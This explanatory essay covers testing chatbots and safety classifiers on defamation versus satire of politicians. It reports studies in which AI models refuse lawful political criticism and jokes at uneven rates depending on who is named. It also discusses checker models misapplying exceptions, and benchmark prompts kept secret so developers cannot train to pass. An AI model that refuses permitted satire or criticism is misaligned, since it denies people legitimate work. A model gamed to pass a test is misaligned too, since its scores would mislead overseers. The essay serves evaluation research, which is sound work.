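*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association. The benchmark sends chatbots prompts designed to elicit harmful answers in twelve categories, with 1,000 prompts for defamation in the official test. An answer counts as defamation if it is "both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person". Meta's *Llama Guard 3*, a model that labels messages in a conversation as safe or unsafe, uses a nearly identical definition.

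Both definitions permit the bridge story, which is verifiably false but too absurd to injure Orbach's reputation. The builder story fails under both because it is false and damaging. In theory, the definitions give the same results as the exemption without mentioning humour.

The results depend a lot on who rates the answers. The AILuminate guidelines tell human raters that "narratives are okay", meaning that characters in a story may say things the chatbot may not say itself. Their example is a bank robber urging on an accomplice. This rule is sensible for invented characters, but a rater could also use it to pass the builder story, which is about a real mayor. The guidelines also let raters use the request as context, which residents who receive a copy of the story won't have, and tell them to give truly ambiguous answers the benefit of the doubt.

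Llama Guard could make the opposite mistake. Its definition has no exception for satire or fiction, and its standard prompt contains only the categories and the conversation, so it has no court records to check. If Orbach really had a conviction, Llama Guard might flag an accurate joke about the conviction. It might also flag the bridge story because a mayor in the story makes a corrupt sale.

Neither definition helps much in catching the other errors. AILuminate grades a chatbot by its percentage of violating answers, so one that refused everything would earn the top grade. It also files each violation under the category of the prompt that produced it. If a prompt about another subject led a chatbot to falsely accuse someone of bribery, the accusation wouldn't lower its defamation grade. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes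 a classifier that merges defamation and hate speech into one class. A developer couldn't tell from a high score in that class whether a model's roasts contained false charges or slurs.

### Rules with exceptions

Meta lets developers replace Llama Guard's category descriptions with their own, so a developer could add the humour exemption. That works only if the checking model can follow a rule with exceptions, an ability that *SafePyramid* tested in June 2026.

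A language model wrote the benchmark's 1,000 conversations, which cover ten domains. The 30 defamation scenarios include the comedy press release, the roast monologue, a campaign flyer accusing a rival of embezzlement, and an obituary that says a dead mayor took bribes. The checking model reads a conversation and a policy, then has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

Each conversation comes with three policies. The easiest has about 16 rules that apply independently. The next adds exceptions, which can suspend a rule, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest restates the policy in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory system, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The table shows how often some of the tested models listed exactly the right rules, across all ten domains.

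| Checking model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The humour exemption belongs in the middle column, because it suspends the rule against false charges when nobody could believe the charge. The scores there look worse than they would for a single exemption, because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and a model that finds only five of them gets no credit. A more lenient measure is the share of rules on which GPT-5.5 and the answer key disagreed, out of all the rules that either marked as broken. With exceptions and conditions, that share was 15%. Newer models may also do better.

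For satire, the kinds of mistakes are more worrying than the scores. Once the policies contained exceptions, most models made more errors on those than on any other kind of rule. In a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on exceptions, the most common cause was applying an exception whose conditions weren't met, which accounted for 43%. Typically the model relied on one phrase that seemed to match and overlooked the rest of the context. A checker that makes this mistake could excuse the builder story based on the word "satire" alone.

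GPT-5.5 also mistook opinions the chatbot reported for the chatbot's own. In one conversation, the chatbot said that some people might argue an AI deserves credit for writing much of a paper, but that most guidelines don't allow AI co-authors. GPT-5.5 flagged it for suggesting that AI could be a co-author. Satire often includes opinions the writer doesn't hold, so a model making the same mistake could flag a story mocking a blogger who accuses everyone of bribery, because it would treat the blogger's accusations as the writer's.

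Asking about one rule at a time raised GPT-5.5's share of exact matches from 35.3% to 51.5% when the rules had exceptions and conditions. The share for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model that OpenAI built for this kind of checking, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A developer should therefore ask a grader the exemption's six questions separately instead of asking whether a joke complies with the whole policy.

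*SafePyramid* is only indirect evidence about jokes, because it tests models that check conversations, not models that write comedy, and all its people are fictional. Its answer key comes from votes among language models, although human experts agreed with the answers in more than 90% of the cases they reviewed.

### Refusals involving real names

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising real leaders and governments around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that protect political speech and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. All the requests came from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws didn't apply to the person asking.

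The result matters here because political criticism is close to satire, even though a critical poem isn't necessarily a joke. Repeating the request with different leaders also revealed inconsistencies that a single refusal couldn't show. Some models' refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, but the same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board warns that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused. A tester should record what a model does with each name and give its stated reasons little weight.

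The Board used few prompts and didn't try to find out why the models behaved this way. The models may have absorbed the restrictions from their training data, or developers may have added them on purpose.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) tested eight models with 64 lawful but controversial requests each. The models refused less often than in an earlier round of tests, The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), in which most chatbots refused more than 40% of requests. All the models except DeepSeek's were more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts. Tests that compare jokes about different people should therefore ask for the same format each time. If a model writes a satirical essay about Orbach but refuses a satirical post about another mayor, the difference in format may explain the refusal.

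### Comparisons between political sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposite political sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped equally with both requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

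Some requests were for humour ("tell me a funny story…"), but Anthropic didn't report a separate score for them, so a model could score well overall despite a serious problem with humour. If the pairs were evenly divided among the test's nine types of task, about 150 of them were humorous, and a model could fail nearly half of those and still score 95% by passing everything else. The pairs also contrasted viewpoints rather than named people, and mostly concerned American politics.

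Using a Claude model to grade Claude models is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But two graders can agree on a wrong rating. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that makes this mistake might accept a polite paragraph about the burdens of public office when the user asked for a roast.

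*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested five models by telling them who was asking for a joke and whom it was about, then swapping the two. The models refused men who asked for jokes about women more often than women who asked for jokes about men. They also refused teenagers who asked for jokes about senior citizens more often than the reverse, but readily helped people mock their own group. These jokes were about groups, so the pattern may not hold for a named minister. It is still a good reason to compare how models handle jokes about male and female politicians.

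None of these tests compares jokes about named politicians from rival parties.

### A small test of the exemption

A developer could fill that gap with a few hundred requests. Three features of each joke idea would be varied independently, with two options per feature, to give eight versions. Fifty ideas would make 400 requests.

| Feature | One version | Other version | What the exemption requires |
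|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mayor Orbach | A mayor from another party with the same record | The same treatment |
| Charge | She sells the bridge to a troll | She takes 40,000 euros from a builder | Write the troll, exaggerate the bribe |
| Frame | "Write a satirical story" | "Write a story" | No difference, since a copied story loses the request |

As with the training pairs, inventing the mayors avoids producing a collection of ready-made smears. It also lets the tester supply files that give both mayors in a pair the same record. But a test with invented names can't show whether a model has learned to refuse jokes about anyone famous.

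A reasonable compromise is to use invented mayors throughout and add real politicians only to the absurd versions. The test would then miss a model that writes believable false charges only about people who appear in its training data.

Human raters should see each answer without its request, as a resident would. They should say whether it is a joke, describe in one sentence what it says the mayor did, and say whether they believe she did it. The one-sentence description shows what people would retell. The tester should mix in real and invented news reports, because a few people will say they believe anything. Several raters should judge each answer, because even attentive raters often disagree about whether a single sentence is satire.

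A separate group of raters would see the request and the mayor's file, and would look for charges that came from neither the user nor the file. Only this comparison would let them tell that the model had added the envelope of cash. They would also judge whether a refusal was justified.

When comparing parties, the tester should replace each name with "the mayor" so that raters' own politics matter less. Raters should also score how harsh each joke is, because a model could roast both mayors but be gentle with one and vicious with the other. MLCommons has tried something similar with prompts that differ only in gender, using software to compare how positive or negative the answers are. That would be a crude measure for roasts, which are all supposed to be negative.

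Ghosh and colleagues keep their official prompts secret so that developers can't train a model to pass, a precaution that would also be useful here. They warn that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester should send every request more than once.

A model that adds no invented charges to 100 roasts could still have a true error rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 roasts without an error (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a 1% rate would mean many false accusations from a chatbot with millions of users, and ruling it out with the same confidence takes about 300 roasts without an error.

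### How many of a grader's flags are right

People can read the answers to 400 requests, but a developer who wants to check every new version of a model will probably need an automated grader. Suppose that a grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean answers. It reads 1,000 answers, of which 20 contain a believable false charge and 980 don't:

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- Wrong flags: 0.05 × 980 = 49
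- Total flags: 18 + 49 = 67

Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are correct. Clean answers outnumber violations 49 to 1, so even a grader that sounds accurate, with a small error rate on clean answers, produces mostly false flags. A developer who reported every flag as a violation would put the violation rate at 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, a correction is possible:

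true rate ≈ (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction depends heavily on knowing the false-flag rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 67 flags would imply a violation rate of about 0.8%.

Reducing false flags improves such a grader much more than catching the last few violations. Lowering the false-flag rate to 1% would make about 65% of the flags correct, while raising the catch rate to 100% without changing the false-flag rate would make only 29% correct.

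People should read all 67 flagged answers before anyone draws conclusions from them, and they should also read some of the 933 that the grader didn't flag. The grader missed two violations among those 933, and a random sample of 100 has only about a one-in-five chance of including either.

Ghosh and colleagues tuned AILuminate's grader to miss few violations, accepting many false flags in return. They point out that this has a limited effect on most grades, because the same grader also scores the models used for comparison. But the top grade has an absolute limit of 0.1% violations, so a model that never broke a rule would still miss it if the grader wrongly flagged 5% of its answers.

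Comparisons between parties are also unreliable if the grader makes more mistakes about one of them. Suppose one party has had more bribery scandals in the news. A grader might then associate its politicians with bribery and wrongly flag more of the harmless jokes about them. These errors would make the model seem to defame that party more often.

### 160 jokes against 130

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 matched pairs of requests for jokes, identical except that one names a politician from group A and the other a politician from group B. The model writes 160 of the jokes about A (80%) and 130 of those about B (65%). To tell whether the gap could be chance, the tester has to look at what happened within each pair:

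| | Wrote the joke about B | Refused the joke about B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the joke about A | 110 | 50 |
| Refused the joke about A | 20 | 20 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 70 pairs in which the model treated the two names differently. If the names made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, 35 each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

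z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6

Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the model almost certainly treats these two sets of names differently. With a 95% margin of error, the true gap is between about 7 and 23 percentage points.

The totals alone wouldn't be enough for this calculation, because the model could also have reached 160 and 130 by writing only the joke about A in 70 pairs and only the joke about B in 40. Then z would be about 2.9, which is weaker evidence for the same gap.

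The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester made all 200 by combining 50 jokes with the same four pairs of politicians, one politician whom the model always refuses to mock could account for much of the result, which would then be weak evidence about how the model treats that politician's party.

### When equal rates are unfair

A z of 3.6 shows that the model treated the names differently, but the difference could still be fair. Suppose every request was for a joke about the politician taking bribes, and 160 politicians in group A had bribery convictions, compared with 130 in group B. A model that wrote the joke for every convicted politician and no others would produce the totals above. A tester who looked only at the rates would call that model biased, even though it had followed the exemption perfectly.

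Suppose the developer responds by training the model until it writes 145 jokes about each group. The rates are then equal and z is 0, but the model must be refusing at least 15 jokes about real convictions in group A and writing at least 15 unsupported charges against group B. Equalising the rates has made the model worse at both things the exemption is meant to do, and both kinds of error favour group A.

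Comparing error rates is therefore better than comparing the number of jokes. For each group, the tester would calculate how often the model refuses a joke that the record supports, and how often it writes a believable accusation that the record doesn't support. A fair model should have similar rates for both groups on each measure, even if it writes more jokes about one of them. Using invented mayors with identical records avoids differences between the groups' records, but a tester who uses real politicians has to look up each one's record.

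Public records can be unfair. In a country that jails its opposition, dissidents have criminal convictions, while the ministers who had them arrested do not. A model that treats every conviction as a fact it may joke about would mock the dissidents more freely than the ministers, and a test based on the same court records would not detect this bias. Someone therefore has to decide which courts to trust before the test begins.
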